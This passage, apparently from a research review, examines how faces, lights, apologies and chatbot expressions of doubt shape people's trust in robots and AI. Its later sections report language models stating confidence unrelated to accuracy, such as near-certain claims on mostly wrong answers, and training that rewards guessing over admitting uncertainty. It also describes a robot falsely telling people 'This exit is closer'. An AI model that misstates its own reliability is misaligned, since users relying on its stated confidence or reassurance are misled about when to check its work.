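Even an accurate display can mislead people. A smiling car may be stopping while another car comes past it in the next lane. If several people are waiting, one of them may think the car is stopping for them when it has detected only someone else. The moving segment of the light strip might help with the second problem, but the experiment had only one pedestrian at a time.

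### What people read into a robot's face

Morales, Carter and colleagues (2019), in *Interaction Needs and Opportunities for Failing Robots*, tested all three steps by showing facial expressions on a failing robot. The robot, Baxter, packed groceries for 64 people, half of whom saw the expressions on its screen. Its face was happy when things went well. When it repeatedly failed to pick up a cereal box, its face changed from happy to surprised to sad. At another point, its face turned red and angry as it threw a foam potato past the participant or swung its arm close to them.

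Of the 32 people who were shown Baxter's face, 5 said they hadn't noticed its expressions. Fifteen thought the face was helpful or otherwise a good feature, and 11 said it had changed how they saw the robot, which they described as angry with them or sad about its difficulties. Twenty-four of the 32 helped Baxter with the cereal box, compared with 21 of the 32 people who weren't shown the face. This difference could easily be due to chance, so there is little evidence that the expressions changed what people did, even though most people noticed them.

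The sad face was a reasonable choice for a robot that needed help. The angry face was supposed to acknowledge a malfunction, but it gave people the wrong idea about why the robot had failed. One participant thought that dropping the cereal box was an accident because Baxter looked sad, but that a later failure was deliberate because it looked angry.

People can also read intentions into a machine without a face. When Sawyer's arm took a curved path in the 2025 experiment, one participant suspected it of faking a move towards the wrong square. But human-like features may make this more likely. *Fostering trust in human-robot interaction via perspective-taking and anthropomorphism* (2026) found that, in an industrial simulation game, these features increased people's emotional distrust of a robot and led them to suspect it of bad intentions. So a misunderstood human-like cue can cause undertrust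 as well as overtrust.

People also confuse signals that look too similar. Kunze and colleagues chose a heartbeat partly because people have trouble telling similar facial expressions apart, and the positions of Sawyer's eyes for near and far squares were also hard to distinguish. Designers can exaggerate the differences, as Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch did, but a face with a few very distinct expressions can show only a few levels of uncertainty.

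Meanings and preferences also vary between countries. *Teaching Cars How to Speak Human* compared external vehicle displays in China, Germany and the United States. Symbols worked best in Germany, while both symbols and human-like displays were suitable in China. A company that tested a smiling car only in Germany or only in China could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the other country.

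Finally, a familiar feature can lead people to expect the abilities that usually go with it. heise online's *People are more likely to attribute consciousness to robots with eyes* reports on two tests, with 200 and 100 people, that used pictures of humanoid robots with and without eyes. People can make a similar mistake about a car with eyes on the front, even if they don't believe it is conscious. They may assume that it can't detect someone standing behind it, although its sensors may cover every direction.

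Baxter's expressions also suggest that the robot can detect its own failures, because it looks sad when it drops something. In the experiment, the researchers had planned the failures and could match the face to them. A robot at work that didn't detect its mistake would keep looking happy, and someone who had learned to rely on its face might assume that all was well.

### Lights, icons and speech

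Some robots use lights instead of a face. Kim Baraka and Manuela Veloso fitted a mobile service robot with animated lights that showed its state to people nearby. According to research summarised by Morales and colleagues, people can interpret light signals on unfamiliar robots because they already have expectations about what such signals mean. Lights can also show how urgent a problem is. Most people have plenty of experience with warning lights, so they can draw on past experience to read lights as well as faces.

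A light is less useful for showing people what to do. In another experiment that Morales and colleagues describe, people helped a robot more effectively with a phone app than with lights and buttons on the robot. A red flash might show that something is wrong but not whether to move an obstacle, press a button or keep away.

Icons can be more specific, but people often misread them. Rössger, Acevedo and colleagues (2024), in *The Rolling Robot and the Human Brain*, showed 20 people animated icons for handing control of a car from the driver to the automation, and asked what each one meant. The best result was for a detailed icon for taking one's feet off the pedals, which 95% understood. Only 30% and 40% understood the two icons for taking one's eyes off the road. Some people took them to mean the opposite, such as "look at the road" or "don't fall asleep".

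That mistake is fairly harmless because the driver will pay more attention than necessary, but the reverse mistake could cause a crash. Comprehension tests should therefore record what people think a signal means as well as how many get it right.

The human-like icon in this test, a picture of an avatar, also confused people, who thought it stood for facial recognition, sleep mode or maintenance, among other things. Rössger and colleagues expect it to be clearer in a real car, where drivers would also have speech and other context.

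Of the 64 people who watched Baxter fail, 29 suggested that a robot should use audio messages to show that something is wrong, 14 suggested facial expressions and 10 suggested an error message on the screen. Speech can reach people who aren't looking at the robot, although it would be less useful in a noisy factory. Designers can also combine words with a face, as in the earlier Baxter experiment that put explanatory text beside a sad expression. On the prescription reader, the puzzled face could catch the pharmacist's eye while the words "check the dose" showed what to do.

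## What happens to trust after the machine makes a mistake

While the prescription reader is accurate, a pharmacist who understands its limits may behave just like one who simply likes its face, because both accept its readings. A mistake can reveal the difference. Calibrated trust falls as much as the mistake warrants. It may fall a lot if the reader misread a clearly printed dose, and hardly at all if someone had spilled coffee on the sheet.

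A human-like cue could lead people to forgive mistakes they should learn from, or it could raise their expectations so high that they give up on a useful machine after one bad reading.

### How far trust should fall

In an invented example, two pharmacists, Ana and Ben, both expect the reader to be right 80% of the time, and then both see it make five mistakes in a row. Ana holds her belief as if it came from 10 past readings, 8 of them right. Ben holds his as if it came from 50, 40 of them right. Each can update by adding the new readings to the old ones:

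new estimate = (past right readings + new right readings) / (all past readings + all new readings)

After five mistakes in a row, Ana's estimate drops to 8/15, or 53%, and Ben's to 40/55, or 73%. Ben would have to see 25 mistakes in a row for his estimate to drop to 53%.

Ben's slower response is right only if the five mistakes were unrepresentative. They might all have come from one doctor with bad handwriting who has since retired, and the reader might still be right about 80% of the time on everyone else's. But if a scratch on the scanner now makes the reader wrong half the time, Ana's response is much closer to right. If a reader is right 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the chance that any five readings in a row are all wrong is about 1 in 3,000, so both pharmacists should suspect that something has changed. If the scanner is scratched, even Ana's response is too slow,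 because readings from before the scratch are poor evidence about the machine after it.

Trust tends to lag behind reliability, as Desai and colleagues found with their remotely operated robot. The worry is that human-like cues might lengthen this lag. Apart from any effect on first impressions, a friendly face might make Ana respond like Ben, as though she had seen 40 more readings than she has.

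### Do people forgive human-like machines more easily?

*Almost Human* provides the main evidence that human-like cues help trust survive a machine's mistakes. In three experiments, de Visser and colleagues gave people advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and made the advice gradually less reliable. Trust in the more human-like agents held up better, especially when there was more uncertainty. The researchers call this resistance to breakdowns in trust "trust resilience". The differences between agents largely disappeared when the agents used human-like behaviour to repair trust, so an agent's behaviour after an error may matter more than its appearance.

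The advice in these experiments was getting worse and the errors were representative, so a quick response like Ana's was appropriate. People who held on to their trust were to some extent failing to learn, though their resilience may be good for a company that wants people to keep using its product.

One argument for resilient trust is that people may otherwise overreact to a mistake. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016) had people follow a robot to a meeting room in a simulated office. The robot either went straight there or took a detour through another room. A fire alarm then went off, and people had 30 seconds to get out. When the robot had gone straight to the room, 71% of people followed it to an exit, compared with 24% when it had taken the detour. One detour is weak evidence about whether a robot can find an exit. But people lost very little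 by refusing to follow it, because a marked exit was about equally close.

A human-like face could help people if it kept them from abandoning a machine that was still right two-thirds of the time. Whether resilient trust is a benefit therefore depends on where trust would have ended up without the face. A smaller fall in trust isn't enough to settle this, so researchers would need to compare people's sensitivity (d') and response bias (c) before and after the errors.

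The effect itself is also in doubt. *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* (Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl, 2024) repeated the test with 60 people, who guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. After each guess, they got a recommendation from a human, a robot, a smart speaker or a computer, rated their trust and gave a final answer. The recommendations were right 100%, 67.5%, 50% or 0% of the time. Trust declined differently across the agents, but there was little evidence that it was resilient for any of them. Each person worked with all four agents, so disappointment with one may have carried over to the others and hidden a real difference.

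By contrast, in an experiment that George Mason University described in 2026, participants' levels of oxytocin, a hormone usually associated with bonding, rose when an expressive robot violated social expectations. Higher levels were correlated with declining trust and less willingness to follow the robot's recommendations. The correlation doesn't show that oxytocin caused these changes, and breaking a social expectation is not the same as giving wrong advice. One of the researchers noted in Fortune (2026) that the participants were all young men and that the team used only one robot design.

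High expectations might explain why a human-like robot would lose more trust than a plain one. In the experiment by Ullrich and colleagues, 110 people imagined leaving their cat with a feeding robot for four weeks. Those who had read enthusiastic reviews of the robot trusted it more at the start than those who had read bad ones (5.3 against 4.7 out of 10). After it failed in the fourth week, they trusted it less than the other group did (3.0 against 3.9). If a face raises expectations as a good review does, it could also make people lose more trust after a failure.

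### Mistakes that nobody notices

The cat experiment also shows a simpler obstacle to learning from errors. On each of the 28 days, participants chose between a safari and a dull drive to check that the robot had fed the cat. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks and then failed on three days in a row. The cat died if the participant went on safari on those days, and 58% of the cats died.

Average trust rose from 5.0 before the trip to 7.8 after three weeks, then fell to 3.4 at the end of the fourth. Checks dropped from 3.2 in the first week to 2.3 in the third and rose only to 2.6 in the fourth. This small rise may understate how much people changed their behaviour after losing trust, because many of the fourth week's decisions came before the failures. Also, only people who made the car journey saw whether the cat had eaten, so those on safari had no reason to start checking.

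Overtrust can persist because people who check a machine less find fewer of its mistakes. Suppose the prescription reader gets 20 of every 100 readings wrong. Out of 100 readings, a pharmacist who checks 20 at random will find about four mistakes, and one who checks five will find about one. If the second pharmacist assumes that the unchecked readings were right, the machine will seem to be 99% reliable rather than 80%. A decorative face that leads people to check less would therefore give them fewer chances to learn that they trust the machine too much.

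### Regret, apologies and explanations

Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues (2016), in *Believing in BERT*, tested whether expressive behaviour could reduce people's dissatisfaction with a robot's mistake. Twenty-one people made a pretend omelette with three versions of BERT2, a humanoid robot that handed them polystyrene eggs. One version was silent and made no mistakes. Another was also silent, but dropped an egg and then tried a different way of handing it over. The third also dropped an egg, but it changed its expression, apologised aloud and warned people that it would try another method. At the end, it asked whether it had got the job.

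Fifteen people chose the talking robot, even though working with it took 50% longer. Six chose the robot that made no mistakes, and nobody chose the silent robot that dropped an egg.

People's preference for this robot doesn't show that regret makes up for errors, because the robot had other advantages. It asked people whether they were ready before it handed them anything, and one participant said this removed the nervousness about when to hold out a hand. A robot that asked these questions but never apologised might have been just as popular. Choosing a kitchen assistant is also different from relying on one, and two of the people who chose the talking robot said they would reconsider if the task were for work. Hamacher and colleagues suggest that people may even lie to avoid hurting a robot's feelings, in which case trust questionnaires could be least accurate for the robots that seem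 most upset.

Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, compared different degrees of awareness. Fifty-four people each solved six shape puzzles with a robot that failed once in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It either froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to pick one up. Afterwards it did one of three things:

- carried on as if nothing had happened;
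- said that something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked the person to fix anything that needed fixing;
- named the fault, apologised and, if a piece was missing or in the wrong place, corrected it.

Average trust fell from 6.66 out of 7 after the first, faultless puzzle to 5.69 after the first failure. Later failures did not cause another drop of that size. This is roughly how a calibrated person would respond, though it may also look like resilience. The robot placed four pieces in each puzzle, and its overall failure rate was about one piece in eight after the second, fourth and sixth puzzles.

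When the robot misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up, people trusted it more if it acknowledged the problem than if it carried on. The vague apology and the specific explanation worked about equally well. When the robot froze, acknowledging the problem made no significant difference to trust, perhaps because many people took the pause for ordinary processing time.

Some of the extra trust was probably justified. A robot that asks people to look for a mistake is safer to work with than one that leaves them to discover it, and one that corrects its own mistakes is better still. But people's ratings did not clearly distinguish the robot that asked people to look from the one that corrected itself. The experiment did not measure reliance, so it can't show whether people checked the robot's work at the right times.

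### An apology should help people predict the next mistake

Apologies can change people's behaviour without giving them any useful information. In Robinette and colleagues' simulated office, some robots apologised for the detour or promised to do better. Neither made a significant difference when it came immediately after the detour. When the robot apologised or promised during the fire, however, people followed it about as often as they followed the robot that had never taken a detour. An empty speech bubble did not have this effect, so the effect depended on the words.

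The robot had done nothing in the meantime to show that it had improved. In another version, it told people "This exit is closer", which also worked, although the exit was about as far away as the marked one. Robinette and colleagues recommend that robots wait to address a mistake until people next have to decide whether to trust them. This may be good advice for a robot that knows the way out, but it would work equally well for one that doesn't, and people in a fire have little time to find out which one they are following.

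The evidence about timing is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The later promise worked significantly better than the earlier one, but the two apologies did not differ significantly. The researchers also excluded people who could not identify the robot's message afterwards, so the results may overstate how persuasive the messages would be to everyone in a real emergency.

Carter and colleagues' model implies that an apology improves calibration only if it helps people foresee errors. Suppose the prescription reader misreads a dose and displays "Sorry, I got that wrong". The pharmacist learns that the machine has detected this mistake, but not where to expect the next one. If it adds, "I often confuse 1 and 7 in Dr Shah's handwriting", the pharmacist can check Dr Shah's prescriptions and worry less about the others.

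Some invented figures show how much this could help. Out of 100 readings, 25 are of Dr Shah's prescriptions, and they contain 15 of the reader's 20 mistakes. A pharmacist who checks all 25 and accepts the rest will accept 70 of the 80 correct readings and only 5 of the 20 wrong ones, which gives a d' of about 1.8. An apology that only expresses regret doesn't help the pharmacist tell correct readings from wrong ones, so it can only change how many readings the pharmacist accepts.

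Explaining a mistake doesn't necessarily help people predict the next one. The puzzle-solving robot told people that it had not fully closed its gripper, which explained why a piece was still on the table but not when the gripper might fail again. If the robot had trouble gripping one particular shape, it might have been better to tell people that.

Still, specific explanations may have some advantage. Tabatabaei and colleagues summarise earlier research in which LeMasurier and colleagues found that detailed explanations restored trust better than general acknowledgements. Promises are riskier. Nesset and colleagues found that when a robot promised to improve and then failed again, trust fell further than when it had not responded to its failure at all. That reaction seems reasonable, because the second failure showed both that the robot still made mistakes and that its promises were unreliable.

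People may respond differently to a robot's apology than to a person's. *Broken Trust* (2024) compared a robot that kept failing with a human actor who did the same. How the robot tried to repair trust significantly affected how much people trusted it, but the actor's approach made no significant difference. This may be because people know less about robots and so give more weight to what a robot tells them.

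To find out whether human likeness makes an apology more effective, researchers need to vary both. Esterwood and Robert did this by combining four repair strategies with more and less human-like robots. However, their preliminary analysis had only 19 to 24 people per group, so comparing any two groups could reliably detect only a large difference.

### Following a robot that has just failed

People sometimes trust a robot that has failed, even if it doesn't apologise. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) describes an experiment in a real building, run by a team that included the researchers behind the simulated office. A robot led each of 26 people to a room, and for half of them it performed badly on the way. It went into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust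 a Robot?* (2016). The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When people opened the door, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door they had come in by.

All 26 followed the robot. In further tests, some people followed it even after an experimenter told them it had broken down. When the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture across the entrance, most people did not leave the way they had come in. According to Gizmodo, two of the six people went into the room, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left through the emergency exit.

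This result is alarming, but it doesn't show that human-like cues cause overtrust, because everyone saw the same robot and there was no plainer machine to compare it with. The robot had white "arms" for pointing, but also red lights and the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. The researchers suggest that people saw it as an authority figure. A flashing arrow with an official label might have had the same effect.

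Some participants may also have had a sensible reason to follow the robot. They could see smoke in the corridor, and a robot built for emergencies might have information about where the fire was. That is a much less convincing reason to follow it into a dark room full of furniture.

In the simulated office, by contrast, most people refused to follow a robot that had taken a detour. Smoke and time pressure may make people look for anyone, or anything, that seems to know what to do. Or perhaps participants in a university building assumed that the researchers would not let a robot lead them into danger. A test on a screen may therefore mislead designers about how people will respond to errors in an emergency.

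### How quickly confidence comes back

Apologies may be unnecessary if the machine soon succeeds again. In the betting experiment by Violette and colleagues, people watched videos of a plain robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in a bin, and bet before and after each one. The researchers combined each bet with the person's confidence in it into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin toss) to +5 (very confident in the robot). The table shows how much the average score changed after the first video.

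| What the robot did | Change if the video ended there | Change if the robot then succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without picking it up | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze for 15 seconds | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Put a reusable flask in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |

The score rose by 1.31 among people who saw the robot succeed without failing first. The scores in the right-hand column did not differ significantly from that increase or from each other, so a failure followed immediately by a success did no detectable harm.

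The differences between the kinds of failure are less certain, but people seem to have minded clumsiness more than choosing the wrong object. Of those who saw the robot throw away the flask, 42% thought it had succeeded, though for someone who wanted to keep the flask, throwing it away would be the worst failure in the table. A robot that moves smoothly may therefore lose too little trust when its judgement is poor.

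Everyone then watched two more videos, in which the robot succeeded. By the end, 95% of participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5. People whose first video had ended in failure scored an average of 3.88, compared with 4.58 for the others.

Betting on the robot at this point was reasonable. Someone who initially expected it to succeed half the time, and gave that expectation only as much weight as two past attempts, would put its chance of success at 60% after one failure and two successes, and at 80% after three successes. The score is not a probability, so we can't say exactly how large the gap between the groups should have been. But an average of 3.88 out of 5 seems high for a robot that had failed in one video out of three. One participant decided that "the error from the first attempt has been resolved", although the videos showed neither the cause of the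 failure nor any sign that anyone had fixed it.

The robot had no face and never apologised, so people can regain confidence quickly without human-like cues. An apology can change people's decisions more when they must decide before seeing the machine succeed again, as in the simulated fire. The pharmacist sees another reading within seconds, but has to check it against the paper to know whether it is correct.

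## Chatbots that say "I'm not sure"

Suppose the pharmacist asks a chatbot whether two drugs are safe to take together, and it answers, "I'm not sure, but it seems so." The words "I'm not sure" are a status display indicating that the answer may be wrong. They are also human-like, because "I" suggests a speaker with doubts. Designers can give the same warning without the human-like form by writing "This answer may be wrong." They can also use the human-like form without any warning, as in "I'm happy to help!"

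A chatbot's expressions of doubt may also have little to do with how likely its answer is to be wrong, because the large language model behind it generates them in the same way as the rest of its text. The designers of the car's heartbeat connected it to visibility, so it did not have this weakness.

### An experiment with medical questions

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, ran an early large test of how people respond to such doubt. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few could answer from memory. Everyone could search the internet, and three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the eight answers were right. The first group's answers expressed no doubt. In the second group, four answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure,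 but it seems like". In the third, four began with impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

The researchers chose at random which answers would express doubt, so the doubt was as uninformative as SAM's random inflection.

| | No doubt | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
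| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.30 | 4.34 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | |
| Minutes per question | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 | 1.57 |

First-person expressions of doubt significantly lowered people's agreement with the AI and confidence in it, and significantly raised their accuracy, compared with answers that expressed no doubt. Impersonal doubt had smaller, non-significant effects in the same directions. Neither kind changed how long people took overall. The people without AI were the fastest and the most accurate. They searched the internet for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% in the group whose AI expressed no doubt, and they had no wrong AI answers to mislead them.

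Kim and colleagues also reported accuracy separately for questions the AI got right and wrong, which makes it possible to estimate d' and c from the group averages:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No doubt | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 | −0.82 |
| First-person doubt | 90.2% | 52.2% | 1.24 | −0.67 |
| Impersonal doubt | 88.7% | 59.9% | 0.96 | −0.73 |

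First-person doubt seems to calibrate trust here, since people accepted fewer wrong answers and no fewer right ones. This is odd because the doubt appeared at random, so it carried no information about whether an answer was right. It may have prompted people to check the answers and find out for themselves. People in the first-person group reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of the doubtful answers and 23% of the others.

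But if checking the doubtful answers were the whole explanation, people should have judged those answers better than the rest, and they did not:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| First-person group, answers without doubt | 93% | 56% |
| First-person group, answers with doubt | 89% | 48% |
| Impersonal group, answers without doubt | 95% | 67% |
| Impersonal group, answers with doubt | 83% | 52% |

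In both groups, people accepted fewer of the answers given with doubt, whether those answers were right or wrong. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d') was about 1.3 with or without doubt in the first-person group, and 0.9 with doubt and 1.2 without in the impersonal group. So the doubt made people more cautious about an answer without helping them judge it, as one would expect of doubt expressed at random.

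Much of the first-person group's advantage came from answers that expressed no doubt. The group accepted 56% of the wrong answers of this kind, compared with 67% in the group that never saw any doubt. Seeing doubt in some answers may make people warier of all of them, or the 92 people in this group may simply have been more careful. The breakdown can't show which explanation is right, because it was exploratory and each person judged only about two wrong answers of each kind.

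### What the word "I" contributes

These results don't establish that "I'm not sure" works better than "It's not clear". First-person doubt differed significantly from no doubt and impersonal doubt did not, but the two wordings did not differ significantly from each other in agreement, accuracy or confidence. They differed significantly only in people's willingness to use the system, which was lower with first-person doubt.

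Some of the results suggest the opposite. The impersonal group agreed with 71% of the answers that expressed doubt and 85% of those that didn't. The gap in the first-person group was smaller, 73% against 80%, and not significant. When the AI was wrong, the first-person group did better than the impersonal group mostly on answers that expressed no doubt, where both groups read the same words.

The word "I" doesn't appear to have made the system seem more human, either. Its average rating for human likeness was 3.00 out of 5 when it expressed doubt in the first person, 3.13 when it expressed doubt impersonally and 3.07 when it expressed no doubt.

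The two wordings also differ in meaning. "I'm not sure" suggests a problem with the system, whereas "It's not clear" could mean that doctors disagree. When Kim and colleagues asked participants why the system expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group mentioned its limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often mentioned conflicting sources or a hard question (52% against 41%). If first-person doubt does reduce reliance more, it may be because people can see more clearly what to distrust.

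A fairer test would compare "I'm not sure" with "This system is not sure". Kim and colleagues cite a similar experiment in which an AI called ShapeBot introduced its reasoning with either "I think" or "ShapeBot thinks". The wording affected how much people relied on it. But those phrases express belief, and people might respond differently to the same change in an expression of doubt.

### Words, percentages and highlighting

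Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, used a similar task but took the uncertainty from the model. Each of their 192 participants answered eight medical questions using answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty. The others saw one of three displays, none of which used the word "I": a bar with a percentage for the whole answer, a diagram with a percentage for each step of the argument, or red highlighting on the words with the highest model uncertainty.

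None of the displays improved accuracy, which was 66% without a display and between 62% and 65% with one. The highlighting showed uncertainty, yet it raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. People who saw the diagram searched the web on 25% of questions, down from 34%, and were less likely to follow the links in the answer. The diagram may have convinced them that they had already examined the answer closely enough.

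The single percentage made people less confident in their own answers, but no better at choosing which of the AI's answers to accept. They accepted about 77% of the AI's right answers and 55% of its wrong ones, compared with 83% and 52% without a display, although the difference in selectivity was not significant. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the model's estimates were too confident to help much, and that the questions were very hard.

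The two experiments can't establish that words work and numbers don't, because they used different models and Villavicencio and colleagues did not test doubt expressed in words. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) compared words and numbers more directly, with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some screenshots showed confidence as a label ("high" or "low"), a more prominent speech bubble or a percentage (85% or 30%). Others put it in words next to icons for the sources, such as "Plant experts agree" or "Not many sources list these same instructions". High and low confidence appeared with both right and wrong answers.

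People who saw high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those who saw low confidence rated it at 3.62. Right and wrong answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, respectively. So an arbitrary statement of confidence affected people's judgement as much as whether the answer was right, and neither affected it much. The ratings did not differ significantly whether confidence was shown as words, labels, bubbles or percentages. On a separate question about trust, percentages scored lowest, but only slightly below labels (d = 0.13).

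Participants in this experiment didn't have to act on an answer, so people might respond more strongly when choosing a real dose. But the experiment offers little evidence that a chatbot can solve the problem by switching from words to numbers.

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people, who disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked, so there was no need to check again. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. Most still preferred percentages because they seemed more exact.

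Words are ambiguous too, since people interpret "very confident" in widely different ways. A percentage has one correct reading, which a designer could explain with a sentence such as "About 85 in 100 answers with this score are right". But the designer would first have to make sure this was true.

### Doubt next to a citation

Many chatbots now cite sources, so users often see expressions of doubt alongside citations. A citation helps people who check whether it supports the answer, but for everyone else it mainly makes the answer look well supported. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations raised trust even when the support was weak. Warren and colleagues summarise an experiment in which sources made people more confident in their answers. Those who checked the sources were better at telling when to rely on the AI, but checking did not eliminate overreliance.

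Expressing doubt might therefore be useful if it makes people open the source. Sohn, Hong and Park tested this in a pilot study with quiz questions, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*. Some answers began with "I'm not sure", and each came with a citation that was either supporting or irrelevant. People opened the source for 70% of the answers that expressed doubt and 30% of those that didn't. After opening it, they accepted 58% of the answers with a supporting citation and 16% of those with an irrelevant one.

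Only six people took part, and some of the results are hard to explain. The published averages imply that when people did not open the source, they accepted about 62% of the answers with matching citations and nearly all of those with irrelevant ones. One would expect roughly equal rates from people who hadn't seen the sources. The study also doesn't report acceptance separately for right and wrong answers. A matching citation doesn't prove that an answer is right, because the source may be mistaken.

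Pairing expressions of doubt with sources deserves a larger test, because doubt can then be useful even if it is not very informative. A chatbot that expresses doubt and provides a good source makes it easier for the user to find out whether the answer is right. Without the source, the user can only guess.

### Pronouns, warmth and displays of ability

Many of a chatbot's human-like cues don't indicate whether its answers are correct. It can use "I" in every sentence, speak aloud or ask about the user's day and still give the wrong dose of a medicine. In their experiment on generational differences, Cohn and colleagues varied the pronoun and the voice, but no version expressed doubt.

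The evidence on warmth is mixed. In the ten-country experiments, a warm, informal chatbot seemed more human but did not receive more points in the trust game. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let 60 people adjust a chatbot's personality with sliders while they talked to it about stress, a nightmare and a leadership problem. Participants found the chatbot more human-like and reported greater trust in it. They also valued the control the sliders gave them, which could have raised trust even if the chatbot had sounded like a machine. The added trust may seem unwarranted, since the sliders changed the chatbot's manner and not its knowledge, but a conversation about a nightmare has few right or wrong answers on which to test people's reliance.

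Designers can also try to make an assistant look capable. Mao, Shi and colleagues (*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, 2026) put an AI assistant on a Reddit page and showed it to 270 Reddit users. The assistant only summarised the post for some users, while for others it also tagged the topic and checked facts. Half of the users also saw a short explanation of why the assistant had produced its output.

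People who saw three functions recognised that the assistant could do more. Neither the extra functions nor the explanation reliably made it seem more intelligent, human or trustworthy. These features are not human-like in themselves, but the result suggests that what people notice in a display may not change their trust.

People who thought the assistant more intelligent tended to see it as more human and to trust it more. When Mao and colleagues controlled for perceived intelligence, people who saw the assistant as more human were more likely to think it meant well, but not reliably more likely to think it able or honest. This result fits what Calhoun and colleagues found about benevolence, but it is only a correlation.

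### Does the stated confidence match the accuracy?

Researchers test how well a model's doubt predicts its errors by asking it many questions with known answers, having it state its confidence in each answer, and comparing that confidence with its accuracy.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, explain the main measures. The most common is expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher groups answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

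ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

Suppose a chatbot states 90% confidence in 100 answers and gets 70 right, and states 60% confidence in another 100 and gets 55 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 and 5 percentage points, so its expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap here, is 12.5 points. The chatbot is overconfident in both groups, but more so in the one where it states higher confidence.

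A chatbot that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means confidence is no better than a coin toss at telling them apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. If confidence in right and wrong answers forms bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.60 corresponds to a d' of about 0.36, and 0.75 to about 0.95.

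*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested eight models, including Gemini Flash 3 and Kimi K2 Think. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence. It then chose, in a separate step, whether to give the answer to an imaginary user or replace it with "I don't know".

Across the models and tests, stated confidence predicted whether an answer was right with an AUC of 0.51 to 0.77, so in some cases it was almost useless for finding errors. In the worst example, Google's Gemma 4 stated a confidence of 100 out of 100 for more than 98% of its answers on one test but got fewer than half of them right.

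Stated confidence was better at predicting whether the model would stick to its answer, by an average of 0.16 AUC. The same was true of models that reason step by step before they answer. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects the model's readiness to commit to an answer. If so, "I'm sure" reflects something about the machine's state, but not whether its answer is correct, which is what the user most needs to know.

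A language model's internal probabilities are often a better signal than the confidence it states. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and researchers can use the probability of its chosen answer as a measure of confidence. In the four models that Kumaran tested without step-by-step reasoning, this measure gave AUCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. The comparison was less clear for reasoning models, because their uncertainty may be spread over a long chain of reasoning, and the probability of the final answer captures only part of it.

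Models also have trouble choosing words to fit a known level of uncertainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and other models sets of numbers and had them choose a phrase to describe the uncertainty. GPT-5.4 always chose the same phrase for the same case, but all the models kept to a narrow range of moderate phrases however uncertain the numbers were. Politeness may explain some of this, since people also soften their statements for social reasons. Still, a reader couldn't use such phrases to tell great uncertainty from slight uncertainty.

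Users of the leading chatbots have little published information about how far to believe them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the developers' reports on nine recent families of models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Outside testers fill part of the gap. For example, Scale AI has models state their confidence on the 2,500 difficult questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and reports calibration error as well as accuracy. But a model's calibration on expert exam questions may differ from its calibration on drug interactions or tax forms.

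Training may partly explain the overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most tests give a model no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, so guessing is the better strategy. They also cite evidence that the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant can improve its accuracy while worsening its calibration, which makes its confidence less informative.

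### What users pick up

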